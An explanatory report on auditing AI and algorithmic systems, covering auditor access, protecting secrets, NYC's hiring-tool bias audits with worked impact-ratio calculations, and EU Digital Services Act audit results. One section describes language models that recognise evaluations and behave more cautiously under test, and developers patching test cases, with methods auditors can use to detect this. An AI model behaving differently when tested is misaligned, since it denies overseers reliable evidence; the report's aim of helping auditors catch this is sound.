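The fairness and cheating tasks used small models with five inputs each, so the exact figures may not hold for commercial systems. Auditors using a different method might also learn more from the same access. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to require the same access for every audit. An auditor testing for bias may learn more from another thousand applicant records than from the model's weights, whereas one who suspects the vendor of faking the answers needs to examine the model's internals.

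### How much access auditors get

Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that the publicly known outside audits of leading models had used only queries and limited documentation. Some auditors have since received more access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the raw text of those models' reasoning for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In an earlier review, METR had also used Anthropic's internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

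Auditors with good access can still face tight limits. OpenAI's investigators in the Hugging Face case were two METR employees and a contractor. They had six days on its premises and seven agreed questions, and according to Goyal and colleagues, they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI invited them back twice, once to clarify how it had compiled the data and once to supply more complete transcripts. It was right to do so, but the gaps came to light only because the investigators noticed them. An auditor with a single visit and a fixed deadline might have had to draw conclusions from the incomplete transcripts.

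Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three standard levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Higher levels combine deeper access to the model with more information about it. They suggest that the highest level may suit models with a sudden jump in capabilities, or cases where a release decision depends on the evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly ties the depth of access to the audit's scope and the level of assurance it is meant to give.

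To assess how a company behaves, auditors need interviews and internal records as much as they need the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that restricted access can leave auditors able to assess what a policy intends but not whether it works. For example, to check whether a rule that engineers must stop a release after a failed test works in practice, an auditor needs the test log, the release dates and a conversation with the person who last tried to stop a release.

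### Protecting secrets during an audit

Companies have good reasons to worry about giving auditors access. A stolen copy of a model could help a competitor or a criminal, and training records may contain personal data. Even query access carries some risk, since outsiders have used it to extract training data and to train imitations of a model. A less admirable reason is that an auditor with deep access is more likely to find something embarrassing.

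Casper and colleagues describe a way to reduce the risk that an audit leaks the model. The company can keep the model on its own computers and let the auditor run tests through a restricted connection. The auditor could develop those tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. The connection is difficult to design because some combinations of permitted results might allow the auditor to reconstruct the model.

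The company can instead bring auditors to a secure room on its premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. This allows more flexible work but makes audits slower and more expensive. Contracts can add confidentiality duties and penalties for breaking them, as in financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that an AI model could summarise material too sensitive to share. The auditor would have to trust the summary, so it seems better for choosing what to inspect than as evidence.

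These measures weaken the argument that secrecy makes deep audits impossible. Deep access still takes resources, which may not be justified for a simple hiring tool. Before refusing access, a company should at least have to offer one of these arrangements.

### Systems that behave differently under test

Test evidence is reliable only if a system behaves in the test as it would in use, and some AI systems do not. Needham and colleagues (2025), cited by Goyal and colleagues, reported that large language models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. A model that detects a test may behave more cautiously than it would with a real user, even if no one at the company planned this. Developers can also cause the problem deliberately. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know about the tests can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

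Sampling calculations can mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 270 of an auditor's 300 trials. Only the other 30 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. If the auditor sees no failures, the failure rate in real use is therefore likely to be below about 10 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that could be inferred if all 300 trials were informative. The auditor usually doesn't know how many trials the model recognised. If it recognised all of them, another 3,000 similar trials would provide no more evidence about real use.

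Auditors can make tests harder for a system to recognise by sending real past requests in their original format, through the same connection that ordinary customers use. They can also keep the test cases secret and compare the results with logs from real use. If a system fails in 0.1 per cent of tests but in 2 per cent of similar real cases, the auditor should distrust the tests. The real cases may be harder, so the comparison works best when the auditor matches them closely to the tests. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that controlled testing does not reveal, so auditors have good reason to read complaints as well.

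An auditor with internal access can look for signs that the model has recognised a test, either in its internal calculations or in the text of its reasoning. The lie-detection results are a reason for caution, because a detector that works on familiar examples may fail on new ones. Finding signs of recognition is therefore stronger evidence than finding none.

Audits are hardest before release because there are no logs of real use to compare with the tests. Companies sometimes use a new model internally first, and records of that work can help, although employees may ask for different things than the public does. Without such records, the auditor should limit the conclusion to how the system behaved under test and set a date to check the system again after release.

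## Worked example: the bias audit of a hiring tool

The calculation that New York City's Local Law 144 requires is short enough to do by hand. Suppose an employer used a tool to screen CVs for a year, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied. The employer interviewed 200 of the men and 150 of the women. The auditor has checked these counts against the employer's records and now has to calculate the result for publication.

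### From counts to an impact ratio

The selection rate is 20 per cent for men and 15 per cent for women. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 for women.

American employers usually compare such a ratio with 0.8, the "four-fifths rule" from federal guidelines on selecting employees. The guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*, and Local Law 144 sets no threshold. In this example, ten more interviews for women would have raised the ratio to 0.8.

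The ratio alone does not show whether the gap could be due to chance. To test this, the auditor can calculate how much the two rates would vary if the tool treated men and women alike. The employer interviewed 350 of the 2,000 applicants, or 17.5 per cent, so the standard error of the gap is

√(0.175 × 0.825 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.017.

The gap of 0.05 is about 2.9 times its standard error (z ≈ 2.9). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about three times in a thousand, so the difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a z of about 2.

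With a tenth of the applicants, the employer would have interviewed 20 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women. The ratio is still 0.75, but z falls to about 0.9, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 35 per cent of the time. The employer could truthfully report "no significant difference", but that would not show that the tool is fair. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.41 to 1.38, so the tool might seriously disadvantage women or favour them.

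Even with all 2,000 applicants, the margin of error around the ratio runs from 0.62 to 0.91. The auditor can be confident that women did worse, but not that the true ratio is below four-fifths. In very large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If an employer selected 20 per cent of 100,000 men and 19.5 per cent of 100,000 women, the difference would be significant (z ≈ 2.8), although the ratio would be 0.975. A reader therefore needs both the ratio and its margin of error, but the city requires only the ratio.

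### What counts as being selected

Suppose the tool shortlisted 600 men and 570 women, and recruiters then chose whom to interview from the shortlist. If the auditor counts shortlisting as the positive outcome, the rates are 60 and 57 per cent and the ratio rises to 0.95.

| Positive outcome | Men | Women | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 200 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 2.9 |
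| Interview, with a tenth of the applicants | 20 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Shortlist | 600 of 1,000 | 570 of 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.4 |

New York City's rule seems to permit either outcome, because it counts anyone "selected to move forward in the hiring process". The employer could therefore publish 0.95 or 0.75 for the same tool, applicants and year.

The auditor can find where the gap arises by calculating the ratio for each stage. Recruiters interviewed 33 per cent of the shortlisted men and 26 per cent of the shortlisted women, a ratio of 0.79. Multiplying this by the shortlisting ratio of 0.95 gives the overall ratio of 0.75. Most of the gap therefore arose after the shortlist.

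Whether the tool caused the second gap depends on how the recruiters worked. If they read the shortlisted CVs without seeing the tool's ranking, the recruiters caused the gap, and 0.95 describes the tool fairly. If they worked down the ranking from the top, 0.95 leaves out most of the tool's effect. The auditor should ask for the rank of everyone who got an interview, because a recruiter may say the ranking had little influence even when nearly all the interviews went to candidates on its first page.

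The stage also matters because the same percentage-point gap gives a higher ratio when more people pass. A gap of five percentage points gives a ratio of 0.75 when the higher rate is 20 per cent, but 0.92 when it is 60 per cent. A vendor looking for a flattering result therefore has a reason to choose an early stage that most people pass. It would be better for auditors to choose which outcome to measure before they see any results, or to report every stage.

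### Tools that give scores

Some tools only score applicants and leave the employer to decide what score is good enough. For these, the auditor compares scoring rates, meaning the share of each group that scored above the median. If 520 of the 1,000 men and 480 of the 1,000 women scored above it, the impact ratio for women is 48% ÷ 52% = 0.92.

But the employer may interview only the 200 applicants with the highest scores. If 125 of them are men and 75 are women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the median because employers set their own cut-offs. The median's advantage is that nobody can choose it to suit the result. An auditor can keep that advantage by reporting the ratio both at the median and at each cut-off that employers use.

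Tied scores can distort the scoring rate too. If a tool gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5 and most applicants get a 3, the median is 3, and only those with a 4 or 5 count as above it. The auditor should check what share of all applicants scored above the median before comparing groups.

### Combined groups and small groups

The ratios for combinations of sex and race can differ greatly from those for sex alone. In the city's example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", the ratio is 0.82 for women but 0.33 for Asian women, because only 3 of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men.

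With groups this small, a few people can change the result. Two more high scores among the Asian women would have raised their ratio to 0.56. Comparing each group with the most selected one adds to the problem. If a tool gave everyone in 14 combined groups of 50 people a 20 per cent chance of selection, the most selected group would typically have a rate of about 30 per cent by luck alone. A group with a rate of 20 per cent would then have a ratio of about 0.67 and appear to fail the four-fifths guide.

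*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports a related objection from an auditor. Analysts traditionally decide which groups to protect before they look at the data, whereas the city's formula makes the comparison group depend on the results. The auditor believed that this ruined the test's statistical validity and made it easier to pick data that favoured the tool. The formula can still reveal a disadvantage for a group that nobody expected to do badly. Auditors could publish the city's ratios alongside a comparison they chose in advance.

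An auditor may exclude groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which can remove low ratios from the results. In the city's example of a CV-screening tool, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. They are 0.7 per cent of the applicants, so the auditor could leave out their ratio. Leaving it out might be reasonable, since one more selection would have raised it from 0.79 to 0.90.

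The exclusion depends on a group's share of the data instead of its size. Four people are 2.4 per cent of the applicants in the culture-fit example, so the auditor must report a ratio for them, however unreliable. In a vendor's database of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900, though that is easily enough people for a reliable rate. A minimum number of people would be a better test than a minimum percentage.

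### Pooled, invented and missing data

An employer can rely on an audit that combines several employers' records, as long as it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution. Suppose a large employer and a small one use the same tool with different settings:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 900 of 4,500 | 900 of 4,500 | 1.00 |
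| Small employer | 100 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 5,000 | 950 of 5,000 | 0.95 |

The small employer selects women half as often as men but can publish a ratio of 0.95. Among real audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include figures from the same underlying analyses. Pooling could explain this without any wrongdoing, but a reader cannot tell how much each report reflects the employer that published it.

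The city has set no quality requirements for the test data that auditors may use in place of missing records, and some auditors have used poor data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that relied on scores from a random number generator, and one in which every group had the same selection rate. Random scores treat all groups alike on average, so an audit based on them does not measure how the tool treats real applicants. An auditor should at least run the actual tool on realistic applications.

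Missing data are a more common problem. Suppose another 500 people applied to the first employer without stating their sex. The auditor must publish that number but leaves these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much such people could change the result by assuming they all belong to one group. If all 500 were women and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for women would be 150 ÷ 1,500, or 10 per cent, and the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. If the tool selected them all, the rate for women would be 650 ÷ 1,500, or 43 per cent, more than twice the rate for men.

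These are extreme cases, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. When they applied this method to published audits, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28 per cent when they assumed that applicants of unknown sex or race had the same mix of sexes and races as the others. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing how many of these applicants the tool selected, which the employer should already know.

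### What to ask, and what readers will not see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The table lists a question an auditor should ask about each choice in the calculation, and what an employer may lawfully omit from the published summary.

| Choice | Question for the auditor to ask | What the summary may omit |
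|---|---|---|
| Positive outcome | At which stages does the tool affect who goes forward? | Results for the other stages |
| Cut-off score | What scores do employers require in practice? | Results at any point except the median |
| Comparison between groups | Could a few people have produced this ratio? | Margins of error and significance tests |
| Small-group exclusion | Is the group large enough for a reliable rate? | The impact ratio of a group below 2 per cent |
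| Pooled data | What is the ratio for this employer alone? | The employer's separate results |
| Test data | Do the invented applicants resemble real ones? | Evidence that they do |
| Unknown sex or race | How many of these people did the tool select? | Their selection rate |

The summary must explain the source of the data, so a conscientious auditor can include much of this voluntarily. Most readers would still need help interpreting the results. A job seeker who sees "0.75" may not know whether a high or low number is bad, and the city does not require employers to explain it.

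### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for audits. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Eleven firms produced the reports, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, where Lam and colleagues work) accounted for more than half.

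Many of the audits did not follow even the simple parts of the rule. In 54 per cent, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Employers must publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86 per cent of cases. In 83 per cent of the audits, sex or race data was missing for some applicants, and in several, these applicants outnumbered the rest. Some employers also replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved.

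Fifty-three per cent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is much less alarming than it sounds, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had only a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about 42 per cent of audits with 23 ratios would still contain at least one that low. Counting low ratios is therefore a poor way to compare tools unless the reader also considers the sizes of the groups.

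One auditor gave tools a "pass" even where most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This does not prove that the auditor was lenient, because a company whose tool failed would have little reason to publish the report. But an employer choosing a tool can learn much less from a pass if failed audits are not published.

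### Looking for audits at 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) is the best early attempt to measure compliance. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students searched in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the searches had missed.

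| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both a report and a notice. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report. Some employers put the documents among privacy policies and diversity statements, where even trained searchers had trouble recognising them.

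The sample does not represent all employers in the city. Wright and colleagues drew it mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, who tend to go into professional jobs. They also added employers whose audits they had found in an earlier search, which probably made publication look more common than it was. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

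An employer that has not published an audit may still be complying with the law, because it may not use a hiring tool or may use one that the law does not cover. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. They found that about 5 per cent of employers had published an audit, but they could not determine what share of the employers with a legal duty had done so.

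Almost all the published results looked good. Wright and colleagues counted nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but they also report that 96 per cent were above it, which would mean about 15 were below. Auditors had omitted a further 20 per cent of ratios under the small-group exclusion, mostly those of indigenous groups.

### What auditors said in interviews

Groves and colleagues invited 42 people and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, has published a report on research it conducted with Data & Society in late 2023. This appears to be the same project, so the two publications should not count as independent evidence. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common a practice is, and some firms with published audits declined to take part. But interviews with auditors can reveal work that is never published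 online.

The auditors' main practical difficulty was getting data. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records. Auditors described vendors who were unwilling to share them and confidentiality agreements that restricted access. One said the firm had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to obtain what it needed.

Some auditors inferred applicants' sex or race from their names, although the city forbids inferred data. One client with no records of sex assumed that half of its applicants were women, because that is roughly true of the national population. An auditor who applied the same assumption to the people selected would get an impact ratio of 1 whatever the tool did. Another auditor said that a dishonest firm "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", because the city gives so little guidance on sampling.

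Wright and colleagues, who worked with the same research team, report that interviewees also said many tools, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths guide. This is hard to reconcile with the published ratios, nearly all of which are above it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit.

### The state's review of enforcement

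In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one compliance problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

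No tribunal had ruled on these potential violations, and one company may account for several of them, but a difference of 17 to 1 is too large to be explained by borderline cases. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the reviews and the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

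The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them. In January 2026 DLA Piper expected the criticism to increase pressure for enforcement, and in April RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) warned employers to stop treating the law as optional. Neither prediction is evidence that the department has fined more employers or tightened its rule, so it is too early to credit the Comptroller's audit with any improvement.

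### Why employers have published so few audits

The number of audits may be low because the law covers few tools. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said it did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. If many employers did the same, the low number could even be a sign that the law had changed their behaviour. But only about 7 per cent of the employers replied, and any that were breaking the law had good reason not to.

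Narrow coverage is also hard to separate from employers' discretion, because coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives the tool's output. Two employers can use identical software and reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit. Groves and colleagues found that vendors had lobbied for a narrower definition, and several auditors considered the result a large loophole. An employer can say that recruiters make the final decision, and an outsider cannot check how often the recruiters depart from the tool's ranking.

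Fear of lawsuits probably explains some of the missing reports. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year of daily violations at $547,500, while a discrimination case could cost much more. A lawyer might reasonably see withholding an audit as the smaller risk, particularly if it contains a ratio of 0.6. The auditors described clients who kept their reports private, which supports this explanation. One employer also withdrew a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may simply have stopped using the tool. This evidence shows that some employers withhold audits, but not how many.

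Weak enforcement makes the other explanations more plausible. An employer that interprets the law in its own favor, or hides a bad result, takes little risk if nobody checks. The department has relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know exists. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they wrote, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by 2025.

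Employer discretion and weak enforcement together seem the most likely main cause. Narrow coverage alone does not fit well with the 17 potential violations the Comptroller found at only 32 companies. Employers can deliberately conceal an audit only if they have commissioned one, and many may never have done so, since they could decide that the law did not apply and expect nobody to question it.

The city could find out by requiring employers to register any software they use to score, rank or recommend applicants, even if they believe they are exempt. An employer claiming an exemption would state how much weight it gives the tool's output, and the department could check a random sample of these claims against hiring records. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit before using a covered tool, and Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that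 scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the results. The second proposal would do more to close the loophole, but it would also make employers pay for audits of tools that hardly affect their decisions. Registering tools would be a cheaper first step, and the city would learn how many such tools there are before deciding whether to require audits of them all.

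## Reporting the conclusion and keeping it valid

Most people who rely on an audit see only the report, and many read only its conclusion. An employer who buys a hiring tool because it "passed" needs to know which version passed, by what measure, and whether the vendor still sells that version.

### What a report has to state

| Item | Example for a hiring tool | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
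| Scope and exclusions | Version 4.2 of the CV ranker, but not the video interview tool | Thinking that the whole product passed |
| Criteria | A named set of published criteria, with the date | Assuming a general judgement of fairness |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable for the bias figures, limited for the risk assessment | Treating both conclusions as equally firm |
| Work done | The auditor recalculated the ratios but ran no new tests | Believing that the auditor tested the tool |
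| Result for each criterion | The tool met 13 criteria and failed one, on the age of the data | Guessing how serious a failure was |
| Overall opinion | One sentence in standard wording | Taking praise in the text for a pass |
| Auditor's interests | The fee, who paid it, and other work for the vendor | Overestimating the auditor's independence |

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced by Prighter, requires most of this from the auditors of very large platforms. The European Commission's delegated regulation, which sets the detailed rules, also requires auditors to justify their sample sizes and report any change of method during the audit, so that they can't drop a difficult test halfway through without readers knowing.

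An audit report with a narrow scope can be accurate and still mislead. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling their users. Facebook and Instagram offered this option, but campaign groups pointed out that the user's choice did not last. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that the accounting firm EY audited both services and did not mention the problem. An auditor who checks only whether the option exists can truthfully answer yes, but a user reading that answer will expect the setting to stay on.

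### Why AI auditing has no agreed set of opinions

Financial auditors choose among four opinions.

| Opinion | Meaning for a company's accounts | Possible equivalent for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | The bias figures are sound |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated problem | The figures are sound except for people who applied by phone |
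| Adverse | Errors are so widespread that the accounts as a whole mislead | The vendor measured the wrong outcome, so every ratio is wrong |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacked the evidence to form an opinion | The vendor withheld its records |

To choose between a qualified and an adverse opinion, the auditor must judge how large and how widespread the errors are. Errors in accounts are mostly amounts of money, so an accountant can add them up and compare the total with the company's profit. AI auditors have no agreed way to add a biased ranking to a missing risk assessment, or to decide how many wrong rankings are too many. Each AI audit scheme therefore has its own scale. Lam and colleagues' criterion audit ends in a pass or a fail, a company either holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or doesn't, and Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

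The lack of a disclaimer is probably the biggest problem with a pass-or-fail scale. If a vendor refuses to hand over its records, the auditor cannot pass the tool, but a "fail" will look the same as one given to a tool that the auditor examined and found biased.

### How the Digital Services Act's audits work

The Digital Services Act is the largest test so far of compulsory outside audits of algorithmic systems. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The companies that run them must pay for an audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met all the Act's due diligence duties, which range from publishing clear terms and conditions to assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The auditor also checks whether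 the company has complied with any codes of conduct it has signed under the Act.

The European Commission's regulation requires reasonable assurance and a separate conclusion on each duty. A conclusion is "positive" if the company complied and "negative" if it did not. "Positive with comments" means the company complied but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the company used.

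A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 80 duties and an independent 3 per cent chance of failing each one, it would have a 91 per cent chance of a negative overall opinion. A platform that fails one duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails forty, so readers need the individual conclusions. The scale has no disclaimer of opinion, but an auditor who cannot reach a conclusion on a duty may leave that conclusion open and explain why.

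If the audit opinion is not positive, the company has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. It may refuse a recommendation if it gives its reasons and sets out any alternative measures.

Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). X (formerly Twitter) hired FTI Consulting instead.

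### Three rounds of results

The companies published their first audit reports in November 2024 and their second about a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two sets. KPMG was one of the auditors, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check its figures against the published reports. The 2024 counts below come from its percentages.

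| Overall opinion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 23 |

*From regulation to reality*, an article in KPMG's magazine *Compact*, counts 18 negative reports in the first round instead of 16. Its count probably includes two services that had negative conclusions on particular duties but no overall opinion. It also describes the negative reports as containing "adverse and qualified opinions", so the Act's single negative grade covers two results that financial auditors distinguish.

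In 2025 the pornography site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. Temu and XNXX had not published a report by December 2025.

The conclusions on individual duties seem to show progress. Negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent, and positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent. Platforms found it hardest to tell people promptly what they had decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43 per cent of reports had a negative conclusion on this duty.

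Some of this progress may come from how KPMG counted. Its percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so a platform's figures improve if its auditor replaces a negative conclusion with none. KPMG also found that X had no negative conclusions in 2025, but X's auditor still gave it a negative overall opinion because of the open investigations. This conflicts with the Commission's rule, which reserves negative opinions for companies with at least one negative conclusion. A negative opinion can therefore mean one failure, many failures or an unfinished investigation.

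Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any service in 2025. Its auditor judged whole articles of the Act, and KPMG applied each judgement to every duty in the article, which exaggerates such changes.

The third round was still incomplete in early December 2026, and nobody had published a count. This round covers more than the earlier ones because companies that signed the EU's code of conduct on disinformation now need an audit of those commitments too, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Scott and Jahangir (2026) reported in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI found Pornhub had failed to protect minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe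 sites.

The next audit rounds will include a chatbot, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties, as do Roblox and Reddit (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). The first audit report on ChatGPT should be complete by about the end of 2027.

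### How auditors handled vague duties

Many of the Act's duties depend on words such as "timely" and "frequently". Holznagel expected the auditors to explain how they understood these words. In its report on Facebook, EY instead copied the legal text as its audit criteria and added "management's definition" where Facebook had one. Under its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no instance of EY giving its own interpretation of the Act or calling Meta's inadequate.

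The auditors were just as cautious about systemic risks. They mostly checked that a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a remedy. For example, the Act requires a new assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. Albert reports that in at least three audits, the auditor recommended a clearer policy on when to do one. Auditors would have had to decide what "critical" means before they could say that a particular launch had needed an assessment.

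The reports contain little about the recommendation algorithms. EY inspected YouTube's code and documentation and found that the main factors in its recommendations matched the public description, but stated that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. This gap matters because a platform can have good procedures and well-meant safeguards that do not work, as *The argument for holistic AI audits* points out.

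Auditors also left out duties that the Commission was investigating, 14 provisions in Facebook's case and six in TikTok's. They explained that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. An industry group that includes the big accounting firms had recommended this approach, and Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds no legal basis for leaving these duties out. Auditors never have all the evidence, and a second opinion would be most useful on these duties. FTI did reach conclusions about X's handling of systemic risks while the Commission was investigating it, so auditing duties under investigation was evidently possible.

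The auditors have a better defence for accepting the company's interpretation of the law, because the European Commission's own regulation requires them to base their criteria on benchmarks that the company supplies. Holznagel replies that this can cover only the choice of measurements, because an auditor who accepts the company's reading of the law audits compliance with that reading rather than with the law itself. He seems right about what the Act requires, but the regulation is more to blame than he allows. When a company meets a benchmark that the auditor doubts, the regulation even requires the auditor to record a "positive with comments".

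Official guidance is probably the best remedy, because it lets an auditor measure a platform against a text that the platform's owner did not write. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which say, for example, that letting users declare their own age is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, but most companies compared their child protection measures with them in the 2026 reports.

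### What the companies and the Commission did next

X received the most critical audit of the first round. FTI found that the company had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation contributed to systemic risks. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce that assessment. In its formal response, X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks because the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI.

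X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the same industry group as the big accounting firms, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditor. Changing auditors is legal and can protect independence, so the switch does not prove that X was shopping for a better opinion. But BDO's lack of a conclusion was predictable from the industry group's guidance.

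The Commission has fined companies on the basis of its own investigations. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over advertising transparency and misleading verification badges, and later fined AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal and unsafe products. In 2024, AliExpress's auditor had reached no conclusion on how the company handled systemic risks. *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) reports that fines under the Act had reached €870 million by December 2026. The audits may have helped the Commission's investigators, but there is no public evidence that an audit led to any of the fines.

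On 4 December the Commission opened a six-week consultation on how well the Act works, including how companies comply with it. The Commission could use the review to settle whether auditors may skip assessing duties that are under investigation.

### Publication, secrecy and audit-washing

The Act lets companies remove confidential information from the reports they publish. This is sometimes justified, since a description of how a platform detects fake accounts would help people create better ones. But confidentiality can easily go too far. When the Commission refused to release a platform's risk assessment, it relied on a general presumption of secrecy without examining the report itself. The European Ombudsman's preliminary view was that this was maladministration. The Commission replied that secrecy also protected the purpose of the independent audit. That might justify withholding the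 assessment while the auditor is at work, but hardly afterwards.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. This is a sensible compromise if the public version keeps the scope, the result for each criterion and a note wherever something is missing. For example, a platform can keep its detection methods secret but still disclose that it failed to test them.

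Goodman and Trehu argue in their German Marshall Fund paper on audit-washing that a poor audit can be worse than none because it can excuse the harm it should have exposed. One of their examples is an outside assessment of Google's privacy programme. US regulators often require such assessments when they settle a case, and the assessments measure a company against its own goals. Google's suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the same period.

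Even a harsh audit may change little. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors published an 89-page report that called some of its decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more, but not all, of their proposals. The Digital Services Act improves on this by requiring a yearly audit and a reasoned reply from the company, although X and Pornhub have replied and still refused recommendations.

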